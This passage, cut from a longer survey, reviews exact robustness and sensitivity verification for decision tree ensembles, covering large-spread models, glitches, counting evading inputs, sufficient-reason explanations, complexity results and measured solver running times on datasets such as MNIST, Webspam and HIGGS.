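| Webspam | L1, 0.004 | 99% | 96% | unknown | 89% |

Accuracy hardly fell under L-infinity distance and fell by at most three points under the other distances. On Webspam, with 101 trees and a budget of 0.0006, the boosted ensemble was 97% accurate and the voting forest 85%. But the boosted experiments did not include REWEMA, where the voting forests lost the most accuracy, so it is unclear whether boosting would help there.

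Large-spread models were not always more robust than ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST under L1 distance, the large-spread model was six points less robust. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the smaller size of the best large-spread models. They selected all models for accuracy alone, but suggest that developers could also select for robustness, since the check is fast enough to run on every candidate.

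For the timing tests, they checked 500 inputs per dataset and compared each large-spread model with an ordinary one of the same size.

| Dataset | Distance | Ordinary model, existing verifier | Large-spread model, new verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity | 172–3,448 s | 3–12 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0 | 23 s | 1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 37–74 s | 4–8 s |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 1–4 s | 3–13 s |
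| MNIST | L0 | 23 s | 1 s |
| MNIST | L1 | 42–157 s | 3–8 s |
| Webspam | L-infinity | 216–2,142 s | 4–5 s |
| Webspam | L0 | 902 s | 2 s |
| Webspam | L1 | 179–424 s | 4–5 s |

On MNIST under L-infinity distance, SILVA was at least as fast as the new verifier, and Calzavara and colleagues could not explain why. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage of the large-spread models grew with ensemble size, from about 10 times for the smaller ensembles to more than 400 times for 125 trees. For ordinary ensembles, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found that the time for exact checks grew exponentially, or as a large power, with both tree depth and the number of trees.

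All these tasks have two classes, a limitation that the reviewers of the boosted paper pointed out. With more classes, an exact check has to compare the scores of two classes at a time, so thresholds would also need to be kept apart between trees for different classes.

### A budget fixed before training

The developer has to choose k before training, and the exact check is valid only for radii up to k, or more precisely, below half the smallest gap between thresholds. If r* is larger than that, the check shows only that it is larger.

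Beyond this limit, the check remains sound under L-infinity distance but can raise false alarms, as it would for the input with x₁ = 11 in the first example. Under L1 and L2 distance, it can miss attacks. Suppose two of three trees share the threshold 10 and x₁ is 9. Raising x₁ by just over 1 switches both trees, but the algorithm counts the change twice and gets an L1 distance of just over 2. At radius 1.5, it would wrongly classify the input as robust. A user therefore needs to confirm that a model is large-spread before trusting the result. Sorting each feature's thresholds is enough to check this.

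A larger budget also reduces the number of trees that can use the same feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it with a budget of 0.015, at most five with 0.1, and at most two with 0.3. The experiments used small budgets. On MNIST, 0.015 is less than four of the 255 steps between black and white. Andriushchenko and Hein's robustly trained stumps had a certified error of 9.2% on the same two digits at radius 0.3, ten times the largest L-infinity budget in the large-spread experiments. Calzavara and colleagues aimed for fast checking rather than robustness, and suggest combining their method with robust training.

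For tabular data, the condition can be less restrictive because it has to cover only the features that an attacker can change, and trees can share the others freely. Calzavara and colleagues used this for two Twitter models, one that detects spam accounts from 15 features and one that detects spam links from 25. Two of the three properties they checked allowed changes only to features that spammers can change easily, such as the number of tweets per day. The third allowed small changes to every feature, measured in standard deviations. Accuracy was at most two points lower than with ordinary boosted models, and checking a property on a whole test set of up to 63,401 inputs took at most 12 seconds.

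Both models satisfied all three properties on every test input, but the properties only limit how far the score can move, so the class can still change. One property allows the score to change by up to 8 when a single feature is changed to any value. On LightGBM's scale, that is enough to move the estimated probability of spam from 2% to 98%.

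## Checks over all inputs, counts and explanations

Checking every record in a test set does not show how a model treats other records. A bank required to show that an applicant's sex never decides a loan needs an answer for all possible applicants. It may also want to know how many applicants a flaw affects, or which features determined a particular decision. These questions all build on the robustness check, and most are harder to answer.

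### Sensitivity

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as sensitive to a set F of features if there are two inputs that differ only in F but receive different classes. If F contains only the applicant's sex, the model is sensitive when it accepts one applicant and rejects another who differs only in sex. For a known applicant, checking this would be a robustness check on a box in which the features in F can take any value and the others stay fixed. A sensitivity check must determine whether such a box contains an evading input for at least one possible applicant.

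In one of their examples, the first of two trees gives 0.1 for all the inputs below. The second tree gives the following values:

- if x₂ < 3, it gives −1.2 for x₃ < 15 and 0.6 otherwise
- if x₂ ≥ 3, it gives 10 for x₁ < 7 and −10 otherwise.

Changing (6, 2, 14) to (6, 2, 17) moves the sum from −1.1 to 0.7, so the model is sensitive to x₃. Changing (6, 4, 14) to (8, 4, 14) moves it from 10.1 to −9.9, from near certainty of one class to near certainty of the other. To distinguish large changes like the second from smaller ones, Ahmad and colleagues define a version with a gap p, in which the model must give class +1 a probability of at least 0.5 + p for one input and at most 0.5 − p for the other.

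For a single tree, an algorithm can compare every leaf of one class with every leaf of the other. The tree assigns different classes to some pair of inputs that differ only in features from F exactly when the boxes of two such leaves overlap in every feature outside F. For any fixed number of trees, the algorithm can first merge them into one tree and still run in polynomial time.

For ensembles in general, the problem is NP-complete even if F contains a single feature. It is in NP because the pair of inputs is a short proof of sensitivity. To prove hardness, Ahmad and colleagues take a 3-SAT formula and add a new variable z with the clause "z is true". They build an ensemble, much like that of Kantchelian and colleagues, that gives class +1 exactly when every clause is true. If the original formula has a solution, that solution gets class +1 when z is true and −1 when z is false, so the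 model is sensitive to z. If the formula has no solution, every input gets class −1, so the model is not sensitive to any feature.

### How shallow the trees can be

This proof needs trees of depth three, and Ahmad and colleagues left depths one and two open. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, settled both with a reduction from subset sum to decision stumps. Given whole numbers u₁, …, u_n and a target G, the ensemble consists of

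- for each number, a stump that gives u_i if feature i is true and 0 otherwise
- one stump that gives −G + ½ if z is true and −G − ½ if z is false.

If the selected numbers add up to s, the output is s − G + ½ or s − G − ½, depending on z. Since s and G are whole numbers, these two outputs have different signs only if s = G. The model is therefore sensitive to z exactly when some of the numbers add up to G. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and G = 8, selecting 3 and 5 gives outputs of ½ and −½. If G = 7 instead, the nearest totals are 6 and 8. A total of 6 gives −½ and −1½, and a total of 8 gives 1½ and ½, so z never changes the class.

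For a known input, it is easy to check whether changing one feature changes the class a stump ensemble predicts. When the check covers all inputs, the hard part is choosing the values that the two compared inputs share. The problem is easy again if only a few features are shared and all the others can vary. Varshney and colleagues add up the smallest and largest contributions of the varying features, then try every combination of intervals for the shared ones.

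As with knapsack, if the leaf values are small whole numbers, a table of all the sums that the shared features can produce solves the problem for stumps. At depth two, small leaf values no longer help. The ensemble built from a Max-2-SAT problem with p clauses has a positive output exactly when at least k clauses are true. Adding a stump that gives 0 if z is true and −p − 1 if z is false produces an ensemble that is sensitive to z exactly when some assignment makes at least k clauses true. No leaf value in this ensemble exceeds p + 1 in absolute value.

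### Searching for a pair

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, describes each of the two inputs with one true-or-false variable per threshold, requires the variables to agree for all features outside F, and passes these constraints to a solver. It rounds leaf values in the direction that makes a pair easier to find, so an answer of "not sensitive" is always correct, but a reported pair may fall slightly short of the required gap. In the experiments, each score had to be at least 0.62 from zero and rounding could account for at most 0.125 of that, so every reported pair still received two different classes.

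SensPB averaged 8 seconds per feature for 80 trees of depth four, and 15 seconds for 50 trees of depth six over 784 features. Greater depth increased the time sharply, to an average of 331 seconds for 60 trees of depth eight. With 100 trees of that depth, some features exceeded the one-hour limit.

Varshney and colleagues' tool, SViM, uses a mixed-integer program instead. It is fast mainly because it compares the two scores without the leaves whose paths test no feature in F. Either both inputs reach such a leaf or neither does, so the leaf cannot contribute to the difference between the scores. SViM finished each of 1,290 two-class tasks within an hour, while SensPB failed to finish 205. The 800-tree models had a maximum depth of five or six, and the models of depth eight had 60 trees, although the abstract mentions 800 trees of depth eight. The search became faster when more features could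 vary, because it had fewer shared values to choose.

A pair of inputs can prove that a model is sensitive even if neither input resembles the data. One pair found for a model of handwritten digits consisted of two shapeless blobs. Varshney and colleagues therefore steer the search towards values that are common in the data and exclude boxes that contain no data points. This reduced the average distance between the pairs and the data from 0.57 to 0.17.

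### Glitches

Some changes of class are unavoidable. A university that admits everyone above a cut-off grade will treat two students with almost equal grades differently. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for changes that reverse themselves, as when a model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two, such that the output at x is higher than both other outputs or lower than both. Its magnitude is

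min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (distance from x⁻ to x⁺),

so tall, narrow spikes have the largest magnitudes.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete. Chandra and colleagues' reduction from 3-SAT gives each clause two trees of depth four, both of which test a new feature r at the root. With convenient numbers, it works as follows:

- The first tree gives 0 if r ≤ 0. Otherwise it gives 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
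- The second tree gives 0 if r > 1. Otherwise it gives 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

If s clauses are true, the sum is 2s when r is between 0 and 1, and s when r is outside that range. This is a glitch whose magnitude can be made as close to s as desired. So with m clauses, a glitch in r of magnitude above m − ½ exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. Using Max-2-SAT instead, with two-literal clauses, lowers the depth to three. The problem is easy for stumps because the effect of changing one feature on the sum does not depend on the other features.

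Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, also uses mixed-integer programming. It found glitches in all 15 models in the main experiment. Finding the largest glitch took between 0.01 seconds and 75 minutes for ten models and exceeded the 5,000-second limit for the other five. Chandra and colleagues report that most searches finish within about an hour and a half for models of up to 1,000 trees and depth eight. In a model that predicts breast cancer, the estimated risk fell sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

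Glitches are much rarer than evading inputs. An existing verifier searched the neighborhoods of 800 test inputs to a diabetes model and found that an attacker could evade the model near 392 of them. For 389 of these, training examples of both classes lay within the same distance, so a model that fits the data has to change its predicted class nearby. Vikriti found only 23 glitches.

### Counting evading inputs

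A robustness check returns "yes" whether one input in a billion evades the model or half of them do. For a single tree, the share of inputs that evade is easy to compute. Leaf boxes do not overlap, so an algorithm can intersect each leaf box of the other class with the region and add up the volumes. The earlier single-tree example gave class B if x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 3, or if x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 2. If both features range from −4 to 4, the region has area 64. The two B leaves cover 6 × 1 = 6 and 2 × 2 = 4 of it, so about 16% of the region evades.

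In an ensemble, the pieces to add up are combinations of leaves, and there may be exponentially many. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the short proofs for an NP problem, such as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The hardest of these problems are called #P-complete. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a count above zero means "yes", and it can be much harder. For example, finding one solution to a list of two-literal clauses takes polynomial time, but counting all the solutions is #P-complete.

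Bassan and colleagues proved that, for tree ensembles with true-or-false features, counting the inputs in a box that keep the original prediction is #P-complete. Subtracting this count from the total number of inputs in the box gives the number that evade. Counting is hard because the inputs that the 3-SAT ensemble puts in class +1 are exactly the solutions of the formula, so counting them means counting the solutions. In the earlier example with three clauses, 11 of the 16 assignments get class +1.

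Counting is also #P-complete for stumps, because an ensemble with one stump per true-or-false feature is a linear model, and Bassan and colleagues list counting for linear models as #P-complete. A table of possible sums again solves the problem if the leaf values are small whole numbers. Shapley values, a popular measure of how much each feature contributed to a prediction, are averages over many such shares. If the features are independent, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for one tree but is #P-hard for ensembles.

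A rough estimate of the share takes little computation for any model. Running the model on about 18,500 random inputs from the region gives the share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But sampling cannot distinguish a share of zero from one in a billion, as a robustness check must. An estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the true share would distinguish them and so settle the robustness check, which makes computing such an estimate NP-hard.

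### Counting sensitive regions

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, May 2026) gives a method for estimating how much of the input space is sensitive. The model's thresholds divide the space into a grid, and the method counts the sensitive cells. A cell is sensitive if crossing at most d thresholds of the chosen features can change the score by more than G. The paper's example has two features with two thresholds each, which makes nine cells. Only the first feature, x₁, may vary, d is 1 and G is 80. If x₂ < 2, raising x₁ past 3 changes the score from 70 to −15. No other single crossing changes it by more than 80, so two of the nine cells are sensitive.

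Their tool, XCount, works in four steps:

1. List all pairs of settings for the chosen features that are at most d thresholds apart.
2. For each pair, fix one setting in each of two copies of the ensemble, remove the branches that no input can now reach, and subtract one copy from the other.
3. Store the difference as a decision diagram, a graph that keeps repeated parts only once, and use it to count the cells where the difference exceeds G.
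4. Combine the results. The same cell can appear for several pairs, so XCount keeps a random sample of the distinct cells found so far and scales up the sample's size.

In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. Under the paper's formula, this limits the sample to about 6,600 cells, regardless of the total number, but the diagrams can still become too large. Of 3,194 tasks with 10 to 100 trees of depth three to six, XCount finished 1,552 within half an hour and 4 GB of memory, while the best general-purpose counter finished 721. For models with more than 400 thresholds, XCount finished fewer than half of the tasks.

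Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. XCount gives every cell the same weight, regardless of its size or how many people it contains, so 1% of the cells could hold far more or far less than 1% of applicants. The count may be more useful for comparing similar models on the same grid. On census data, models trained with a stronger complexity penalty had fewer sensitive cells.

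### Explanations as robustness checks

One way to explain a model's decision is to give a sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values alone guarantee that decision. For example, if a model rejects every applicant with a certain income and debt, whatever else is on the form, then income and debt are a sufficient reason for the rejection.

Checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient is a robustness check on a box in which those features keep their values and all others can take any value. The set is sufficient exactly when the box contains no evading input. This check takes linear time for one tree, as Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) note in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*. For ensembles it is coNP-complete.

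Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder. Consider a tree that accepts an applicant if a is true, and otherwise only if b and c are both true. For an applicant with all three true, a sufficient reason must rule out both rejecting leaves:

- An input reaches the first leaf if a and b are false, so the set must contain a or b.
- An input reaches the second leaf if a is false, b is true and c is false, so the set must contain a or c.

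The smallest sufficient reason is {a}. In general, every leaf of another class gives a list of features, and a sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each list. An attacker under L0 distance needs to reach only one of these leaves, so r* is the length of the shortest list. This is why r* is easy to compute for one tree, while finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, a result Arenas and colleagues credit to Barceló and colleagues.

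It is much easier to find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed. An algorithm starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. The result may not be the smallest sufficient reason. In the example, dropping feature *a* first leads to {b, c}. The method needs one check per feature, so it takes polynomial time for one tree and a series of solver calls for an ensemble.

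This method fails if fixing the features only has to preserve the prediction for a given share of inputs. Suppose a model accepts an applicant unless exactly two of three true-or-false features are true. For an applicant with all three true, fixing all the features guarantees acceptance, fixing any two gives acceptance in half of the cases, and fixing none gives acceptance in 5/8 of them. If the required share is 5/8, the method cannot drop any single feature and stops with all three, although the empty set also meets the requirement. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set without unnecessary features for this version, even for one tree.

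### The second level of the polynomial hierarchy

For a single tree, deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed reason quickly. For an ensemble, checking a proposed reason is itself coNP-complete, so the decision problem belongs to a larger class, Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer could check in polynomial time if it could solve any NP problem in a single step.

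Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason for an ensemble is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Their reduction, from a problem about shortening logical conditions, closes a gap in earlier proofs. Unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal, no polynomial-time translation can convert the problem into a single SAT instance. If the number of trees is fixed, checking a proposed set of features takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP, though it is NP-hard even for one tree.

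The table compares the questions for one tree, stumps, and ensembles of any number of deeper trees. "Small values" means the problem is easy if the leaf values are small whole numbers.

| Question | One tree | Stumps | Deeper ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a given box contain an evading input? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is the model sensitive to a given feature? | polynomial | NP-complete (small values: polynomial) | NP-complete |
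| Does a given feature have a glitch above a given magnitude? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs in a box evade? | polynomial | #P-complete (small values: polynomial) | #P-complete |
| Is a given set of features sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most a given size? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

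## Measured running times of exact checking

The hardness proofs do not show whether the ensembles people train are hard to check. Experiments since 2016 suggest that most are not. A model of 1,000 trees of depth four has up to 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, but in 2019 a solver found r* for such a model in an average of 23 seconds per input. The same solver took more than an hour for a model of 300 deeper trees, though that model has far fewer combinations.

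### Checking as an integer program

Most exact checks use the mixed-integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues published with their hardness proof. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each distinct test in the model gets a variable that is 1 if the test holds and 0 if not, and each leaf gets one that is 1 if the changed input reaches it. Linear constraints keep the tests consistent with one another and with the leaves, and require the values of the reached leaves to add up to a prediction of the other class. The solver minimizes the distance between the original and changed inputs. It first allows fractional values, which gives an easy linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on r*. Then it picks a variable with a fractional value, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats this in both cases. It drops any case whose lower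 bound is no smaller than the distance to the closest evading input found so far. The number of cases can still grow exponentially.

### The 2016 experiment

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their program on 100 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6 that every model in their comparison classified correctly. One model had 1,000 boosted trees of depth four, and another was a random forest of 80 trees with depths up to 22. The commercial solver Gurobi found the minimal perturbation for both models under all four distances. The paper calls the running times acceptable but does not list them.

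Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a hardened model. Before adding each new tree, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to mislead the current model, and added the changed images to the training data with their correct labels. The final model had 1,000 trees of depth six and was trained on more than 11 million such images. Gurobi was still searching after a day on six processor cores, so they used the best evading input it could find in an hour, which gives only an upper bound on r*.

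The hardened model was trained differently from the ordinary boosted model and also had deeper trees, so the experiment could not show whether the training or the depth made it so hard to check.

### Nine datasets in 2019

Chen and colleagues ran the same integer program on boosted models for nine datasets. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and used L-infinity distance. The table gives averages per input for models trained in the ordinary way. The last two columns are for a faster method that proves a lower bound on r*.

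| Dataset | Features | Trees | Depth | r* | Exact time | Time for bound | Bound as share of r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 86% |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 8 | 0.030 | 4.6 s | 0.10 s | 87% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.59 s | 81% |
| Webspam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.40 s | 66% |
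| Forest cover types | 54 | 80 | 8 | 0.028 | 355 s | 3.4 s | 79% |
| Digits, all ten | 784 | 200 | 8 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 8 | 0.014 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 86% |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

The exact method's running times differ by a factor of about 340,000. At 68 minutes per input, it would have taken more than three weeks to check 500 inputs from HIGGS, a dataset of particle collisions. For the last four datasets, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the exact method on only 50 inputs but the faster method on 500, so the shares in those rows are approximate.

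Neither of two shortcuts worked well. One is to stop after the first linear program and accept its lower bound. This bound was only 13% to 31% of r*, because fractional values let an input be partly in one leaf and partly in another, and computing it still took 50 minutes on HIGGS. The other is to run an attack, which took 2 to 12 seconds per input. The evading inputs it found were at an average distance of 1.05 times r* on breast cancer, but 36 times r* on webspam.

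### The multi-level bound

Chen and colleagues' faster method starts from the graph of reachable leaves and stops merging trees before the number of combinations becomes too large. At a given radius, it works as follows:

1. Discard every leaf that no input within the radius can reach.
2. Divide the trees into groups of two to four. In each group, list the combinations of leaves that overlap, and treat them as the leaves of a single merged tree.
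3. Repeat step 2 with the merged trees, as often as time allows.
4. Add up the largest leaf value in each remaining tree, as if the attacker could choose the leaves independently. If the total is not positive, the input is robust at this radius.

In the earlier example with trees A, B and C, the best leaves of the separate trees add up to +2 at radius 2, which doesn't settle whether the input is robust. Merging A and C rules out the pair A1 and C2. The best remaining pair, A1 and C1, has a value of +1, so the total falls to −1, which shows that the input is robust. Merging A and B instead leaves the total at +2, so the result depends on which trees the method merges.

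A ten-step binary search over radii turns this check into a lower bound on r*. On HIGGS, merging the 300 trees once in groups of four gave a bound of 79% of the exact radius in 1.29 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as the integer program. A refinement that also accounts for overlaps between neighboring merged trees raised the bound to 82% but took 22 seconds. On a robustly trained model for all ten digits, the method proved that 78% of test images were classified correctly and robustly at radius 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the integer program.

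Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, point out that each round of merging is exponentially harder than the one before, so the method stalls after a few rounds. It also produces no evading input unless it merges all the trees. Their algorithm, Veritas, builds combinations one leaf at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the best values still available in the other trees, then extends the combination with the highest total. If time runs out, the highest total is still a valid upper bound on what the attacker can achieve. A variant that favors nearly complete combinations finds actual inputs sooner, though not always the best ones.

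### Reachable leaves

All these methods benefit when an attacker has a small budget, because the attacker can then reach few of a model's leaves. Devos and colleagues give an example with three trees that test age, height and body mass index (BMI). For a person aged 60 with a height of 180 and a BMI of 21, changes of less than 5 cannot alter the result of any test on the person's path through the trees, so each tree has one reachable leaf and there is only one combination of leaves to check. With changes of up to 8, the BMI could pass a threshold at 28, which would make a second leaf of the third tree reachable.

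A tree with only one reachable leaf adds a fixed number to the sum, so the difficulty of the search comes from the other trees. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has 100 trees of depth eight, and each test on the input's path independently has a 1% chance of having its threshold within the radius. About 92 trees then have one reachable leaf. If the other eight have two each, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of reachable leaves, compared with about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ combinations of all the model's leaves. If the chance is 10%, about 57 trees have more than one reachable leaf, which makes at least 2⁵⁷ ≈ 10¹⁷ combinations.

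By this reasoning, a larger radius makes the check harder because more thresholds lie within that distance of the input. More trees make it harder because more of them have several leaves that inputs within the radius can reach, and deeper trees make it harder because each path contains more tests. An algorithm that computes r* has no fixed radius, but it has to rule out every evading input closer than r*, so a larger r* makes the computation harder in the same way.

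Chen and colleagues do not report the number of reachable leaves, so their data provide only an indirect test of this explanation. As expected, the small models with 4 and 20 trees took well under a second, while the larger ones with at least 80 trees of depth eight took between 47 seconds and 68 minutes. The 1,000-tree model was fairly fast because its trees were shallow and their splits were spread over many features. It had at most 15,000 splits on 784 pixels, or about 19 per pixel, whereas the HIGGS model had up to 76,500 splits on 28 features, or about 2,700 per feature.

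The running time depends on how many thresholds lie within the radius, so radii from different datasets are hard to compare. A few extreme values in a column can squeeze nearly all the others, and the thresholds between them, into a small part of the range from 0 to 1. HIGGS therefore does not necessarily contradict the claim about the radius, even though its r* is one of the smallest in the table and its check was the slowest.

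A better test is to compare two models trained on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues also trained a robust version of each model, choosing splits by how well they perform under the worst permitted change. Robust training increased r* on every dataset.

| Dataset | Increase in r* | Exact time, ordinary | Exact time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all ten | 24-fold | 367 s | 615 s |
| Webspam | 20-fold | 47 s | 84 s |
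| Fashion-MNIST | 6.5-fold | 1,150 s | 41 min |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 5.5-fold | 23 s | 92 s |
| HIGGS | 3-fold | 68 min | 59 min |
| Diabetes | 2.3-fold | 0.061 s | 0.034 s |
| Breast cancer | 1.9-fold | 0.012 s | 0.009 s |
| Forest cover types | 1.6-fold | 355 s | 305 s |
| ijcnn1 | 1.2-fold | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |

With robust training, the check became slower on the four datasets where r* rose more than fivefold and faster on the other five. This is likely because robust training favors thresholds with few data points nearby, which leaves fewer reachable leaves at any given radius, but also increases the radius that the solver has to search. Nine datasets are too few to be sure, and the robust models for breast cancer and for the digits 2 and 6 also had deeper trees than the ordinary models.

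The robust model for the digits 2 and 6 had 1,000 trees of depth six, the same size as the hardened model from 2016. The solver needed 92 seconds per image, compared with more than a day for the 2016 model. The two experiments used different hardware and training methods, and the 2016 training allowed large changes to a few pixels rather than small changes to all of them. Still, a gap this large suggests that checking time depends on more than the number and depth of the trees.

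### Boosted trees and random forests

More recent experiments cover more inputs and include random forests. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) tried to check 10,000 inputs for each of ten two-class tasks, with limits of one minute per input and six hours in total. The boosted models had 50 trees of depth four to six. The forests had trees of depth ten, and for the integer program they had to be limited to 25 trees because the checks took so long. The last column gives the time for Veritas, which looked for evading inputs within a fixed radius instead of computing r*.

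| Dataset | Boosted trees, integer program | Forest, integer program | Forest inputs not tried | Forest, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 7.7 min | 5.6 h | 0% | 1.1 min |
| Road safety | 10 min | 5.8 h | under 1% | 52 min |
| Prostate | 12 min | 6 h (limit) | 94% | 23 min |
| Digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 20 min | 2.7 h | 0% | 3.7 min |
| Webspam | 24 min | 6 h (limit) | 67% | 13 min |
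| Sensorless | 27 min | 6 h (limit) | 61% | 3 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, two groups | 1.3 h | 4.8 h | 0% | 6.9 min |
| Vehicle | 2.4 h | 6 h (limit) | 83% | 44 min |
| MiniBooNE | 2.7 h | 6 h (limit) | 79% | 3 h |
| HIGGS | 3.7 h | 6 h (limit) | 83% | 60 min |

For boosted trees, the integer program took between 0.05 and 1.3 seconds per input. For forests, it reached the six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets, leaving most of the inputs untried. Those inputs may still have been tractable, since fewer than 1% of the searches that started reached the one-minute limit, and the average search took only about 38 seconds even on the prostate data.

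Depth may explain most of the difference between the two kinds of model. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves and one of depth six only 64, so the 25-tree forests could have eight times as many leaves in total as the boosted models. Veritas was much faster than the integer program on most of the forests, but it looked for the input within the radius on which the model would be most confident of the wrong class, whereas the integer program looked for the nearest evading input.

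Cascioli and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up repeated checks. They noticed that evading inputs for a given model tend to change the same few features, so they allowed only those features to vary and removed the branches this made unreachable. This made the integer program 2.4 to 25 times as fast. Any evading input the reduced search finds is valid for the full model, but if it finds none, only a full search can show whether one exists. On average, the reduced search missed 6.4% of evading inputs. It also exceeded its one-second limit for 70% of the inputs to the HIGGS forest, so even a much smaller problem can take more than a second if the trees are deep.

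*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, from July 2025, compared eight training methods on six datasets, including credit, fraud and malware data. It checked the models with the free solver SCIP on a single core, using a radius at which an attacker could evade an ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs the forest classified correctly. Checking a whole test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On each dataset, the slowest model to check took about 100 times as long as the fastest, and boosted trees were roughly ten times as fast to check as forests.

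Two kinds of robustly trained forest, Groot and Robust, took about as long to check as ordinary forests. This agrees with the mixed results from 2019, and here the radius was the same for all models of a dataset. However, the number and depth of the trees were chosen separately for each method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robust training. Checking Groot and Robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, which makes selecting models for robustness slow.

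In the same study, checks on ordinary forests ran from 10 to more than 1,000 times as fast when the forests had a tenth as many trees. The running time therefore grew at least in proportion to the number of trees, and sometimes faster than the cube of that number.

### Solvers in 2026

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of exact solver on ten tabular datasets. The solvers had to find the nearest input of a chosen class, mostly under L1 distance, with eight processor threads and a limit of 15 minutes per input. With 100 trees of depth five, the two best general methods each solved more than 99% of cases for both forests and boosted trees.

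Exact checking was timed with a newer integer program and with constraint programming, which stores each numerical feature as the index of the interval it occupies between neighboring thresholds. Whenever the constraint solver tries a leaf, it removes all intervals that contradict the leaf's path, then all leaves that contradict the remaining intervals. For forests that average the class probabilities of their trees, constraint programming took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per input, depending on the dataset, compared with 5.8 to 62 seconds for the integer program. Both methods were slowest on the spam data, which has 57 numerical features.

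These times include setting up the problem for the solver. Without setup, the two methods took about equally long on the 100-tree models, so someone who can reuse the setup to check many inputs on one model would gain less from switching to constraint programming. Its advantage grew with model size, in tests of up to 500 trees of depth five and 100 trees of depth eight. Constraint programming was also faster under L0 and L2 distance. Khouna and colleagues did not test L-infinity, so their times are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

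A MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many weighted true-or-false conditions as possible, was usually the fastest method for forests that count votes. A majority vote is easy to express in this form. The solver was not competitive on models that sum leaf values with many digits, which need far more conditions.

Extra requirements can slow the search. Khouna and colleagues also required the new input to look plausible according to an isolation forest, a set of 100 additional trees that detects unusual records. With this requirement, the median times for constraint programming rose to between 9 and 43 seconds. On one small dataset of seed measurements, the time rose from 1.6 to 18.5 seconds.

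Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *CERBO*, asked whether a rejected applicant could gain approval through changes whose sizes add up to at most a fixed limit, as under L1 distance. An integer program can answer this question exactly.

They also developed a method that needs no solver and takes only milliseconds per applicant. It goes through the trees one by one, commits to one side of each tree's first split, and tracks the box these choices leave and the lowest score the model can give there. If that score is positive at the end, the nearest point in the box is a successful change. If not, the result is inconclusive. An ordinary heuristic search found nearly all the successful changes that existed, far more than this method did. The exact program is therefore most useful when the search finds nothing, because it can settle whether any affordable change would succeed.

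## What an exact robustness figure for a tabular model asserts

Robustness studies usually summarize thousands of checks in one percentage. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test rows that it classifies correctly and for which no evading input exists within the chosen radius. Chen and colleagues call this verified accuracy. A figure of 85% is exact only if a solver reached an answer for every row. It applies to a particular trained model, set of test rows, distance measure and radius, and changing any of these could change the percentage greatly.

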